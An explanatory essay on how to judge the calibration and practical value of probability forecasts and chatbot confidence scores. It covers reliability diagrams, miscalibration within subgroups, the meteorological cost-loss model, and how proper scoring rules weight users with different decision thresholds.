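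Consistency bars account for chance, but the evaluator still has to choose the bins. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis et al., 2021) introduced a method called CORP that removes this choice. CORP assumes that answers with higher stated confidence are at least as likely to be right as answers with lower confidence, and uses isotonic regression to find the curve that best fits the outcomes under that assumption.

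The calculation sorts the answers by stated confidence and treats each as its own group, with a share of right answers of 0 or 1. Whenever a group has a larger share than the next one up, it merges the two and uses their combined share. It repeats this until the shares never fall as confidence rises. For example, suppose five answers have stated confidences of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the first and third are wrong. The shares start as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second is larger than the third, so these two merge, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

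The merged groups serve as bins, and the data determine how many there are and where they lie. For a leading European forecasting system's rain forecasts at Niamey, the method put all forecasts from 17% to 38% in one bin and those from 40% to 81% in another. It rained after 12.5% of the forecasts in the first bin and 48.1% of those in the second. The 86 forecasts were too few to support finer distinctions. Dimitriadis and colleagues also add consistency bands to the curve, but these assume that the cases are independent. A test with twenty questions about the same document would violate that assumption.

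CORP's central assumption can also fail. If B swapped its two labels, CORP would merge the two groups and draw a flat line at 0.6. A reader would see that B's numbers were unreliable, but not that they were reversed. An ordinary diagram with two points would show the reversal, so it is the better choice when a model uses only a few levels of confidence and has many answers at each.

### Good calibration overall, bad calibration for some

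Errors in different groups of questions can cancel out, even with good bins and a large sample. Suppose 50 of C's 100 questions are about history and 50 are about dates, and C gets 45 of the history questions and 25 of the date questions right. C's confidence is 70% on every question and it gets 70 right overall, so its point is on the diagonal. Yet it is underconfident by 20 points on history and overconfident by 20 points on dates. The overall ECE is 0, although the ECE within each topic is 0.20.

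Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found a large difference of this kind in Laya, an open decision model. They asked it to choose the user's intention from five options for requests to a voice assistant in Portuguese. They adjusted its probabilities on 1,000 requests by temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme, and tested it on another 1,000. The adjustment lowered overall ECE from 0.110 to 0.045, but ECE was 0.142 in the median topic and 0.312 among requests about dates and times.

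Chance explains part of this, as Brom and Weigang acknowledge. They included topics with as few as 30 requests, and in the example above a perfectly calibrated model had an ECE of 0.15 with 30 answers. If the topics were that small, the figure for the median topic could be mostly noise. The figure for dates and times is twice as high and harder to attribute to chance.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) compares Jev's ECE with the ECE that chance alone would produce. When Jev looked for signs of misbehaviour by AI systems on 31 benchmarks, its ECE was 0.047 with all the answers pooled. The median for a single benchmark was 0.168, against 0.074 for a perfectly calibrated model. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, Jev's ECE was above the level that a perfectly calibrated model would exceed only 5% of the time, whereas chance would account for one or two.

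Adjusting a model to improve its overall calibration can worsen its calibration on some groups of questions. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced the pooled ECE of a small decision model from 1.07% to 0.28%, but raised it from 0.17% to 1.13% on medical questions and from 1.50% to 3.06% on financial ones. All of these errors are small.

Dividing the results by language is especially important because companies often test a model mainly in English. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open decision models on 17 kinds of task in 14 languages. They compared each language with English on matching versions of the same questions, to separate the effect of language from that of difficulty. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Overconfidence was greater than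 in English for 301 of the 325 pairings of a model with a non-English language.

For each model, the researchers then chose a confidence level above which 95% of its English answers were right. Above that same level in Tamil, only 90.0% were right, so the share of wrong answers doubled. The true difference may be larger, because a language model translated some of the test questions. In a separate comparison, such translations were easier for the decision models than human translations in all 23 cases.

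Groups should depend on something the user knows before getting the answer, such as the language or the topic. Grouping items by their correct label can mislead. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, acting as a content moderator, had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. Even a perfectly calibrated moderator would look bad on this test. If it labels 100 posts "harmful" with 90% confidence, 90 of them are harmful and 10 are not. On those 10 harmless posts, its accuracy is 0% despite its 90% confidence.

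It is also hard to guess which groups a model serves badly. Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev to be poorly calibrated on Indian English dialect, but its ECE there was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models they tested on that task. Jev's worst result was on judging empathy in conversations between people supporting each other. It gave 78% of these items a confidence of at least 0.9 and was right on only 38% of them.

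Someone in a badly served group should therefore use results for that group instead of the overall ECE. The Tamil speaker should expect about one wrong answer in ten above the English cut-off, instead of one in twenty. Someone asking Laya about dates can't make this correction from an ECE of 0.312, and needs the group's own reliability diagram to see whether the model is too confident or not confident enough.

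If nobody has published a reliability diagram, a company or an organized group of users can check a sample of answers. Du and colleagues found that choosing a new cut-off for each language from 50 checked answers raised the accuracy of answers above the cut-off to 93.7%, and using 500 raised it to 94.9%. However, fewer answers qualified. In Tamil, 60% of answers were above a cut-off that restored 95% accuracy, compared with 85% in English.

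Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still be useful. In Tamil, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time, compared with nearly 90% in English. A Tamil speaker with limited time can therefore sensibly check the least confident answers first, even though answers given 95% confidence aren't right 95% of the time. On the empathy task, by contrast, Jev's confident answers were hardly more accurate than its answers overall (38.3% against 37.1%), so high confidence gave almost no reason to skip the check.

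## When is a better weather forecast worth more to the people who use it?

A better weather forecast is worth more to someone only if it leads them to better decisions. Meteorologists study this with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century and reduces a decision to two actions and two sums of money.

### The cost-loss model

Suppose a user can pay C to protect against a harmful event, such as frost. If they don't and the event happens, they lose L.

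| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User protects | C | C |
| User does not protect | L | 0 |

Protecting an orchard from frost for one night might cost a fruit grower $1,000, and a frost might destroy $10,000 of fruit if the orchard is unprotected. If the chance of frost is 30%, not protecting costs 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000 on average, so the grower should spend the $1,000. If the chance is 5%, the average loss is $500, so the grower should take the risk.

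When the event has probability q, protecting costs C and not protecting costs qL on average. The user should therefore protect when qL is greater than C, or equivalently when q is greater than the cost-loss ratio, C/L. This grower's ratio is 0.1, so the grower should protect whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%. A neighbour who has the same fruit to lose but pays $5,000 for protection should protect only when the chance exceeds 50%. On a night with a 30% chance of frost, the grower should protect the fruit but the neighbour should not.

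Real cost-loss ratios tend to be low. In *Predictability and economic value*, David Richardson gathers estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Because preparing costs much less than the loss it could prevent, people in these trades should often prepare for weather that probably won't come.

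### Relative economic value

Relative economic value measures how much of the saving from a perfect forecast a real forecast provides. The starting point is what the user would pay with no forecast, knowing only the climatology, which here means how often the event happens. If it happens on a share o of occasions, always protecting costs C each time and never protecting costs oL on average, so the user picks the cheaper of the two. With a perfect forecast, the user would protect only when the event was coming and would pay oC on average. The value of a real forecast is then

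V = (expense with climatology − expense with the forecast) / (expense with climatology − expense with a perfect forecast).

A value of 0 means the forecast is no better than climatology, and a value of 1 means it is as good as a perfect forecast. The value is negative if the user would have done better to ignore the forecast.

Suppose that frost comes on 20 nights out of 100. The grower would pay $100,000 to protect every night and lose $200,000 by never protecting, so climatology costs $100,000. A perfect forecast would cost 20 × $1,000 = $20,000. Now suppose that a forecaster, X, gives an 80% chance of frost on 20 nights, of which 16 have frost, and a 5% chance on the other 80, of which 4 have frost. The grower protects on the first 20 nights, for $20,000, and loses $40,000 in the four frosts on the others. The total is $60,000, so

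V = ($100,000 − $60,000) / ($100,000 − $20,000) = 0.5.

The value differs from user to user, so meteorologists plot it against C/L, and the curve usually rises to a peak and then falls. For X's forecasts, the value is 0 up to a ratio of 0.05, rises to 0.75 at 0.2, and falls back to 0 at 0.8. X's forecasts don't change what users outside this range do, because those with ratios below 0.05 should protect even on the nights X rates safest, and those with ratios above 0.8 should not protect even on the nights X rates most dangerous.

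The peak is where C/L equals the frequency of the event, here 0.2. At that point always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so climatology helps least in choosing between them. The height of the peak is the share of events with a warning minus the share of non-events with a warning. X's 80% forecasts preceded 16 of the 20 frosts and 4 of the 80 frost-free nights, so the height is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

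### Why probabilities are worth more than a yes or no

Murphy proved in 1977 that fully calibrated probability forecasts are worth at least as much to every user in the cost-loss model as either climatology or yes/no forecasts.

The comparison with climatology follows from the rule for when to protect. Take all the nights on which the forecaster gives a probability p of frost. Because the forecasts are calibrated, frost comes on a share p of those nights, so the average expense per night is C for a user who always protects and pL for one who never does. A user who follows the rule pays the smaller of the two. This is true for every value of p, so over the whole season that user pays no more than someone who always protects or never does.

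When a yes/no forecast is made from probabilities, someone else has chosen the threshold. A user who has those probabilities can do at least as well, because they could act at the same threshold, and they will often save more by using their own.

Suppose a second forecaster, Y, gives a 40% chance of frost on 50 of the 100 nights, including all 20 with frost, and a 0% chance on the other 50. If Y could announce only "frost" or "no frost", whichever was more likely, Y would announce "no frost" every night. A grower who trusted those announcements would lose $200,000, twice the cost of protecting every night. With Y's probabilities, the grower would protect only on the 50 nights with a 40% chance of frost and pay $50,000.

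Murphy's result holds only if the yes/no forecast is not based on better information than the probabilities. The probabilities must also be calibrated, because the rule uses them without adjustment. Richardson notes that a weather service can generally correct unreliable probabilities by recalibrating them.

### When a more accurate forecast is worth less

X and Y are both perfectly calibrated, but X is more accurate by the Brier score (0.07 against 0.12). The grower still pays $10,000 less with Y's forecasts. The forecasts have the following values to users with different cost-loss ratios.

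| Cost-loss ratio | Value of X's forecasts | Value of Y's forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Y identifies nights when frost is impossible, so someone with cheap protection can safely go without it for half the season. X identifies nights when frost is very likely, which helps someone whose protection is expensive. If a weather service replaced Y with X, its Brier score would improve, but everyone with a ratio below about 0.13 would be worse off, including every trade in Richardson's list.

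Murphy and Ehrendorfer showed in 1987 that a forecast's value to users can fall as its accuracy rises. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, attribute this to the lack of a single measure that captures every aspect of accuracy, even for yes/no forecasts. If a service judges its forecasters by the share of events they warn of, forecasters can raise their scores by warning more often. Users for whom false alarms are expensive then lose money even as the scores improve. Doswell and Brooks also imagine a service that is wrong every time. Its accuracy could not be worse, but a sensible user would do very well by preparing for the opposite of each forecast.

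A better forecast is guaranteed to be worth at least as much to every user when it contains all the information in the old one. Users could then recover the old forecast from the new one, so they can do at least as well with it. Bröcker's result about resolution has the same condition. Neither X nor Y contains all the information in the other, which is why each is better for some users.

### The same calculation for a chatbot's answers

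The cost-loss model also applies to a chatbot if the harmful event is a wrong answer and protecting means checking the answer. Suppose checking costs $2 (C) and always finds the right answer, while relying on a wrong answer costs $10 (L). The user should check when the chance of an error exceeds 20%, and so rely on the answer when the confidence exceeds 80%. This user threshold, t, equals 1 − C/L. If checking costs $8, the threshold falls to 20%.

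The table gives the cost of 100 answers to someone who takes each assistant's stated confidence at face value.

| Assistant | Cost if checking costs $2 | Cost if checking costs $8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $300 (checks none, 30 errors) | $300 (checks none, 30 errors) |
| B | $150 (checks 50, 5 errors remain) | $400 (checks none, 40 errors) |
| C | $200 (checks all) | $300 (checks none, 30 errors) |

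B is therefore the best assistant when checking is cheap and the worst when checking is expensive, because its stated confidence then changes nothing.

A shows how poor calibration can harm users. When checking is cheap, A's user would pay $200 by checking everything, but pays $300 by trusting A's stated confidence. With a perfect guide to A's errors, the user would pay $60, so the value of A's stated confidence is ($200 − $300) / ($200 − $60), or about −0.71.

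### What weather services have found

Much of the evidence on probability forecasts comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), where Richardson works. Its ensemble forecast runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. A single run predicts only whether an event will occur, so the share of runs in which it occurs is used as the event's probability.

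Richardson compared the single forecast with the ensemble on forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, made five days ahead for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. The single forecast gave users with ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. It had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6, so it would not have helped at any of the ratios he lists for real trades. The ensemble was worth more to every user and had value for a much wider range of them.

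This advantage depends on users acting at the right threshold. Richardson, in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, studied forecasts from January and February 1998 that predicted, six days ahead, whether European temperatures would be more than 4 degrees above normal. A user with a ratio of 0.1 got 40% of the value of a perfect forecast by acting when the ensemble gave a probability of 10% or more, but got nothing by waiting until the probability passed 50%.

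Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, judged that using probabilities can add as much value as many years' development of the forecast model. Many users got more value from the ensemble's probabilities than from a single forecast made closer to the event. Raising the number of runs in the ensemble from 10 to 50 made a seemingly small difference to standard scores but substantially helped a range of users. This is partly because the lowest probability above zero with 10 runs is 10%, which is too coarse for someone who should act when the probability reaches 2%.

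The difference between score and value was even greater for heavy rain. In the winter of 2001–02, more than 20 mm fell in a day on 2% of occasions. The ensemble's Brier score for this event was 6% better than a constant forecast's at the climatological frequency. Yet for users with ratios near 0.02, the forecasts had about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. Someone who looked only at the Brier score might have dismissed a forecast that was very useful to the people most exposed to heavy rain.

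ECMWF found the same advantage for probabilities in later years. Palmer and Richardson (2014) reported in *Decisions, decisions…!* that the ensemble was worth more than the centre's high-resolution single forecast at every cost-loss ratio for summer rain in Europe. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* showed a similar advantage for temperature forecasts made seven days ahead in winter 2021–22.

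An ensemble needs far more computing than a single run, and the same computing could produce one much better forecast instead. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* describes a US weather service test that compared one high-resolution forecast with 14 coarser ones that together needed a similar amount of computing. One day ahead, the coarser ensemble was already worth more to most users, except some with ratios between 0.2 and 0.5. From three days ahead, it was worth more to all of them.

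A fairer comparison would be with a single forecast that has probabilities attached, which a service can estimate from the forecast's past errors. Palmer and Richardson accept that the probabilities make a single forecast more valuable, but report that the ensemble remains better in the medium range. The ensemble can distinguish days when the weather is easy to predict from days when it is not, whereas past errors mostly give an average over both.

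### An airport forecast with real costs

The ECMWF and NOAA studies calculate value for every possible ratio rather than using any particular user's costs. Keith and Mason, in *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, used costs from the airline Qantas. Airlines use yes/no airport forecasts to decide whether an aircraft needs extra fuel in case bad weather forces it to land elsewhere. Keith and Mason asked forecasters for Townsville, Melbourne and Sydney to give the probability, to the nearest 10%, that cloud or visibility would fall below the official minimum.

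For a flight from Singapore to Melbourne, a false alarm cost $1,390 and a missed event cost $10,535. The second figure is the extra cost of a miss compared with a correct warning, so L is the sum of the two figures and the cost-loss ratio is

1,390 / (1,390 + 10,535) = 0.117.

Forecasters should therefore warn of bad weather when its probability exceeds 11.7%. The Melbourne forecasters were in effect warning at about 2%, which Keith and Mason attribute to how the forecasters saw the consequences of failing to warn of bad weather.

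Keith and Mason fitted a statistical model to the forecasters' performance and used it to estimate the cost of forecast errors at each threshold. The average cost was $231 per flight at 2% and $128 at 11.7%, a saving of about 45%. The forecasters tended to overstate the probability of bad weather, so if they aimed for 11.7%, they would warn when the true probability was about 7%. The average cost would then be $135, so most of the saving would remain.

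Under the fitted model, forecasters using the better threshold would catch about 56% of bad weather instead of 85%, but their false alarms would fall from about 15% of the occasions with acceptable weather to under 3%. Because bad weather occurred only 2% of the time, the change would save money overall.

By the same figures, the existing warnings had negative value for this flight. If the forecasters had never issued a warning, missed events would have cost 0.02 × $10,535, or about $211 per flight, which is $20 less than the errors cost at the 2% threshold. The loss came from the choice of threshold, since the forecasters could clearly tell dangerous conditions from safe ones.

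No single threshold would have worked for every flight. The best threshold for a short flight from Sydney to Melbourne was 0.8%, so 2% was too high. Two aircraft due to land in Melbourne at the same time could need different yes/no forecasts of the same weather, but the same probability forecast would work for both.

### Judging an AI weather model

Researchers have since used relative economic value to test weather models that learn from past data. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared Google DeepMind's model of the same name, trained on 40 years of weather records, with ECMWF's ensemble. The researchers tested 50 forecasts from each system against the weather of 2019.

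In a test on extreme heat, above the 99.99th percentile for the place and season, GenCast's forecasts one day ahead had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's for a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05. In another test, on whether a tropical cyclone would be at a given place and time, GenCast's value for a user with a ratio of 0.01 was 11% higher one day ahead, 38% higher three days ahead and 106% higher five days ahead.

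These percentages compare one system's value with the other's. Doubling a value of 0.1 still leaves it far below that of a perfect forecast, so the 106% at five days does not mean that GenCast's forecasts were more useful then than at one day. Price and colleagues checked the two systems against different reconstructions of the actual weather, which makes the comparison less direct. But GenCast had higher value than ECMWF's ensemble across the range of cost-loss ratios, so its advantage for these events does not depend on which user is chosen.

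### Limits of the model

The cost-loss model allows only two actions, but a real user often has more. A fruit grower might run a few heaters on a cold night and all of them on a freezing one. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* uses the example of an orchard with three possible actions and three kinds of weather to show that the more accurate of two probability forecasts can be the less valuable one. The cost-loss model also assumes that protection prevents the whole loss, but heaters may save only part of a crop.

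Users may not know their costs either. Qantas could supply figures for a particular flight, but a household deciding whether to leave before a storm would struggle to estimate the cost of leaving or staying. A service that guesses the ratio for its users risks repeating the mistake of the Melbourne airport forecasts.

The model also assumes that users care only about their average expense. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, studied users who mainly want to avoid a disastrous month. In his example, the event happens on average once in 30 days and the cost-loss ratio is 0.1. Average expense is lowest when the forecaster gives false alarms on 8% of the days without the event. To minimize the loss that a user would exceed in only one month out of a hundred, the forecaster should accept false alarms on 23% of those days.

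If L is $1,000, the formulas in Stephenson's example give an average monthly expense of about $810 for the first policy and $990 for the second, against $1,000 for never protecting. A user who chooses the more cautious second policy gives up almost all of the average saving but receives warnings of about three quarters of the events instead of just under half. The second policy has almost no value by the usual measure, but it may suit a small business that could not survive several losses in a month. The Melbourne forecasters' caution might also seem more reasonable on this view, although a large airline can absorb an occasional diversion.

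Finally, users in the model respond ideally, acting whenever the probability exceeds their ratio and never otherwise. Real people may misunderstand a probability or stop heeding warnings after several false alarms.

### Potential value and observed value

Because of these assumptions, Palmer and Richardson call their measure "potential economic value". In their example, if a perfect forecasting system would save the European economy €100 billion, a real system with an average value of 0.2 would save €20 billion. The €100 billion is hypothetical, and users would save the full €20 billion only if they all acted according to the model.

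To measure a forecast's value in practice, a researcher has to find out what users did with it, what it cost them, and what they would have done and lost without it. Doswell and Brooks argue that surveys are a poor substitute. A study of the US weather service's modernization relied partly on a telephone survey of about 1,300 people, whose answers implied they would pay $24.15 a year for weather services. This figure indicates how much people appreciate forecasts, but not how much money forecasts save.

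Better data on the value of forecasts are hard to get, partly because some businesses keep this information secret, which they believe gives them an advantage over competitors. A forecast can have little value even when the weather it predicts causes large losses. Hail can destroy a crop, but warnings of severe thunderstorms generally come less than an hour ahead, when farmers can do little to protect their fields.

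Doswell and Brooks recommend working directly with users, and cite Leigh's 1995 study of one airline's fuel decisions at one airport. Such a narrow study can establish real costs, but its result may not apply elsewhere, as the two flights to Melbourne show. Keith and Mason also had real costs and real forecasters' probabilities, but they calculated the $103 saving per flight with a model instead of observing it on flights that used the new threshold. The ECMWF, NOAA and GenCast comparisons are further from practice because they assume both the users' costs and their decisions. They are good evidence that probabilities could save users money, but they do not measure how much users actually save.

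## Which users does each scoring rule serve?

Every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of the losses of users with different needs, so choosing a rule partly means choosing whose decisions count most. For a chatbot, the cost-loss model describes these users. Each can either check an answer at cost C or rely on it and lose L if it is wrong, and should rely on it when the chatbot's confidence exceeds t = 1 − C/L.

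To compare users with different costs, we can measure what each gains by relying instead of checking, as a fraction of L. For the user who pays $2 to check and loses $10 on an error, t is 0.8. Relying on a right answer saves the $2, a gain of 0.2. Relying on a wrong answer costs $10 instead of $2, a loss of 0.8. In general, relying gains 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong, and checking counts as 0. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected gain from relying is

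q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t = q − t,

which is positive only when q exceeds t.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used this payoff to test the open model Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The system showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. On trivia questions, the system answered 30.9% of questions when a separately trained judge estimated that chance, compared with 20.2% when it used the model's own recalibrated confidence, and errors among the answers shown fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second question set, NQ-Open, the judge again did better than the model's own confidence, but the average payoff was below zero, so users with those thresholds would have done better to check every answer.

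The average gain per question from Assistants A, B and C, for users who take the stated confidence at face value, is as follows.

| User threshold | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.6, B's user relies only on the 50 answers marked 90% and gains 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15. C's user relies on every answer and gains 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.10. C is better for people who can tolerate enough errors to set a threshold below 0.5. B is better for stricter users, up to a threshold of 0.9, above which nobody relies on any of the three assistants.

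### How users' losses add up to a score

A user who knew which of the assistant's answers were wrong would rely on every right answer and check every wrong one. Compared with this, a real user with threshold t loses 1 − t for each right answer they check and t for each wrong answer they rely on. Adding up these losses over users with different thresholds gives a scoring rule, and weighting the thresholds differently gives a different rule.

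Any rule built this way is proper, because a user makes the best decision when the stated confidence is on the same side of t as the true probability, and a truthful confidence is on the correct side for every user. Under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes/no event can also be built this way. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version of this result in 1966, and Schervish developed it in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extended it from probabilities to other kinds of forecast.

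The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. Suppose the stated confidence is p. If the answer is right, users with thresholds above p check it needlessly and lose 1 − t each. If it is wrong, users with thresholds below p rely on it and lose t each. The weighted sums are

right answer: 2 ∫ (1 − t) dt from p to 1 = (1 − p)²

wrong answer: 2 ∫ t dt from 0 to p = p²

These are the two values of the Brier score.

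The same calculation shows which users an inaccurate confidence harms. If the true probability is q and the model's stated confidence is p, only users with thresholds between p and q make the wrong decision. A user with threshold t in that range loses |t − q| on average. With a weight of 2, these losses add up to (p − q)². A's stated confidence is 90% when its answers are right 70% of the time, which misleads users with thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9. Their weighted losses add up to 0.04, which is exactly how much worse A's Brier score is than C's.

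The logarithmic score weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)). For a right answer, the loss of 1 − t times this weight is 1/t, and adding this up over thresholds from p to 1 gives −ln p. For a wrong answer, the sum is −ln(1 − p). The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so a user who needs 99% certainty counts about 25 times as much as one who needs 50%. This is why the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. The choice between the two rules depends on how much users with extreme thresholds matter.

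Classification accuracy reflects usefulness only for users with a threshold of exactly 0.5. A confidence above 50% counts as a prediction that the answer is right, a lower one counts as a prediction that it is wrong, and the score is the share of these predictions that are correct. A and C score 70%. B scores 80%, because 45 of the answers it marks 90% are right and 35 of those it marks 30% are wrong. Answer accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a different measure. It equals the gain for a user with t = 0, who loses nothing by relying on a wrong answer.

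A measure based only on whether a probability is above or below 0.5 misses differences that matter to users with other thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probabilities for the same claim, such as 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging these gives 0.55, and multiplying their odds gives 0.63. Both results are above 0.5, so classification accuracy can't distinguish them, but a user with a threshold of 0.6 would rely on the claim at 0.63 and check it at 0.55.

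Such measures are still popular. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure of yes/no classifiers at two of the conferences, where more than half of the relevant papers used it. Fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule.

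### Accuracy minus the Brier score

The Brier score adds up losses compared with knowing exactly which of the assistant's answers are right, so it doesn't measure the benefit of having more right answers to rely on. We can include that benefit by adding up gains instead.

Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those with thresholds below p rely on the answer, so the average gain over all users is

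right answer: ∫ (1 − t) dt from 0 to p = p − p²/2

wrong answer: −∫ t dt from 0 to p = −p²/2

Doubling the first gives 2p − p², which equals 1 − (1 − p)². Doubling the second gives −p². In both cases the result is y − (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over all questions, this becomes

2 × average gain = accuracy − Brier score.

| Assistant | Accuracy | Brier score | Accuracy − Brier score | Average gain |
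| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.245 |

C is the most useful on average over these users, although the Brier score alone ranks B first. C's extra right answers help these users slightly more than B's ability to identify its weak answers. A and B tie in average usefulness because A's accuracy is 0.10 higher but its Brier score is 0.10 worse.

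The identity also fixes a problem with the Brier score, which is perfect for a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence. That model's accuracy and Brier score are both 0, so its users gain nothing. For a truthful model, an answer with probability q of being right contributes q − q(1 − q) = q², which rises with q, so the model can't improve this measure by replacing an answer with a worse one.

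On ConfidenceBench, accuracy minus the Brier score is 0.724 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.600 for the human volunteer. Although the volunteer's confidence was more informative relative to accuracy, Gemini would have served the average user better because it answered more questions correctly.

Under Flores and colleagues' own definition of loss, the Brier score is twice the average loss over evenly spread users, not equal to it as they state. For A, the average loss is 0.125 and the Brier score is 0.25. The error doesn't affect rankings by the Brier score alone, but it can change rankings by average gain, which is half the accuracy minus the average loss. Using the full Brier score as the average loss would give average gains of 0.10 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.14 for C, wrongly putting B ahead of C.

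### Equal weight depends on the unit

Even when every threshold gets equal weight, the result depends on the unit in which gains are measured. Dividing by L assumes that an error causes the same loss for every user, while the cost of checking varies. One could equally divide by C, so that a right answer gains 1 for every user and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). Each user should still rely on the answer when the confidence exceeds t, but the gains and losses of users with high thresholds now count for more. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives 0.75 and 0.9 as thresholds used in evaluations of language models. On this scale, a wrong answer loses 3 points at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9.

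Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, averaged these payoffs over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their Behavioral Alignment Score gives p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, and higher is better. They prove that a truthful confidence has the best expected score. Unlike the average gain above, the score multiplies each user's result by 1/(1 − t), so a user with a threshold of 0.99 counts 50 times as much as one with a threshold of 0.5. The three assistants score 0.209 (A), 0.360 (B) and 0.339 (C), so B is now ahead of C, although the thresholds are spread as before.

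The better scale for chatbots depends on whether their users differ more in the effort of looking up a fact or in the harm from a wrong answer. Looking up a fact takes similar effort for a pub quiz and a medicine dose, but a wrong answer about the dose can do far more harm. That favours the scale used by Wu and colleagues. On that scale, though, a few users with very high stakes can dominate the result, and a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the score infinitely bad.

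Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on short factual questions from SimpleQA. All twelve had negative scores, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini, which means that, on this measure, their users would have done better to ignore them. On medical exam questions, all twelve scored above zero. Newer models have since overtaken these twelve.

Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had similar accuracy on SimpleQA (19.4% and 20.2%) and similar expected calibration error, or ECE (68.1 and 68.8 percentage points). But Llama's alignment score was lower, at −2.97 compared with −1.26, because more of its wrong answers came with confidence close to 100%. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 95% to 99.9% adds little to ECE, but it matters to a user who relies only on near-certain answers, because they would disregard the answer at 95% and rely on it at 99.9%.

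Simple changes removed much of the harm. When the researchers asked Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities and used the one it rated most likely, its score rose to −0.25. Recalibrating its original confidence levels using other questions raised the score to 0.02, barely better than never relying on the model. Recalibration therefore mainly stopped Llama from misleading people. Llama still had little to offer because it gave few right answers and had little ability to indicate which ones they were.

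### Leaving out implausible thresholds

An average over all confidence thresholds includes users who may not exist. For example, nobody would take medical advice that has a 5% chance of being right, so a score for medical advice shouldn't depend on how well the model serves someone who would.

Medical statisticians have argued about this problem for years. In medicine, the forecast is usually the probability that a patient has or will get a disease, and a doctor treats or tests when it exceeds a threshold. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots a model's "net benefit" against the threshold:

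net benefit = share of patients correctly treated − share wrongly treated × t/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 10%, the factor t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so treating nine patients unnecessarily cancels the benefit of treating one who needs it. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that the Brier score is a poor guide to clinical usefulness because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. They preferred net benefit calculated at a few realistic thresholds, such as 5%, 10% and 20%.

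Flores and colleagues accept the objection but draw a different conclusion from it. They keep the Brier score's average and restrict it to a plausible range, from a to b. The calculation is simple because a user in that range behaves the same whether the stated confidence is just below a or far below it. The evaluator can therefore move every confidence outside the range to the nearer end. With the factor of 2 restored, the average loss in the range is

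[average of (p* − y)² − average of (y* − y)²] / (2(b − a)),

where p* and y* are the confidence and the outcome after this adjustment.

For B and thresholds from 0.5 to 1, the answers marked 90% keep that number and those marked 30% move to 50%. The first average is then 0.17. In the second, each of the 40 wrong answers moves from 0 to 0.5 and contributes 0.25, so that average is 0.10. The average loss is (0.17 − 0.10) / 1 = 0.07. A perfect guide to B's errors would have given these users an average gain of 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, so their actual average gain is 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08.

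| Thresholds spread evenly over | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.245 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

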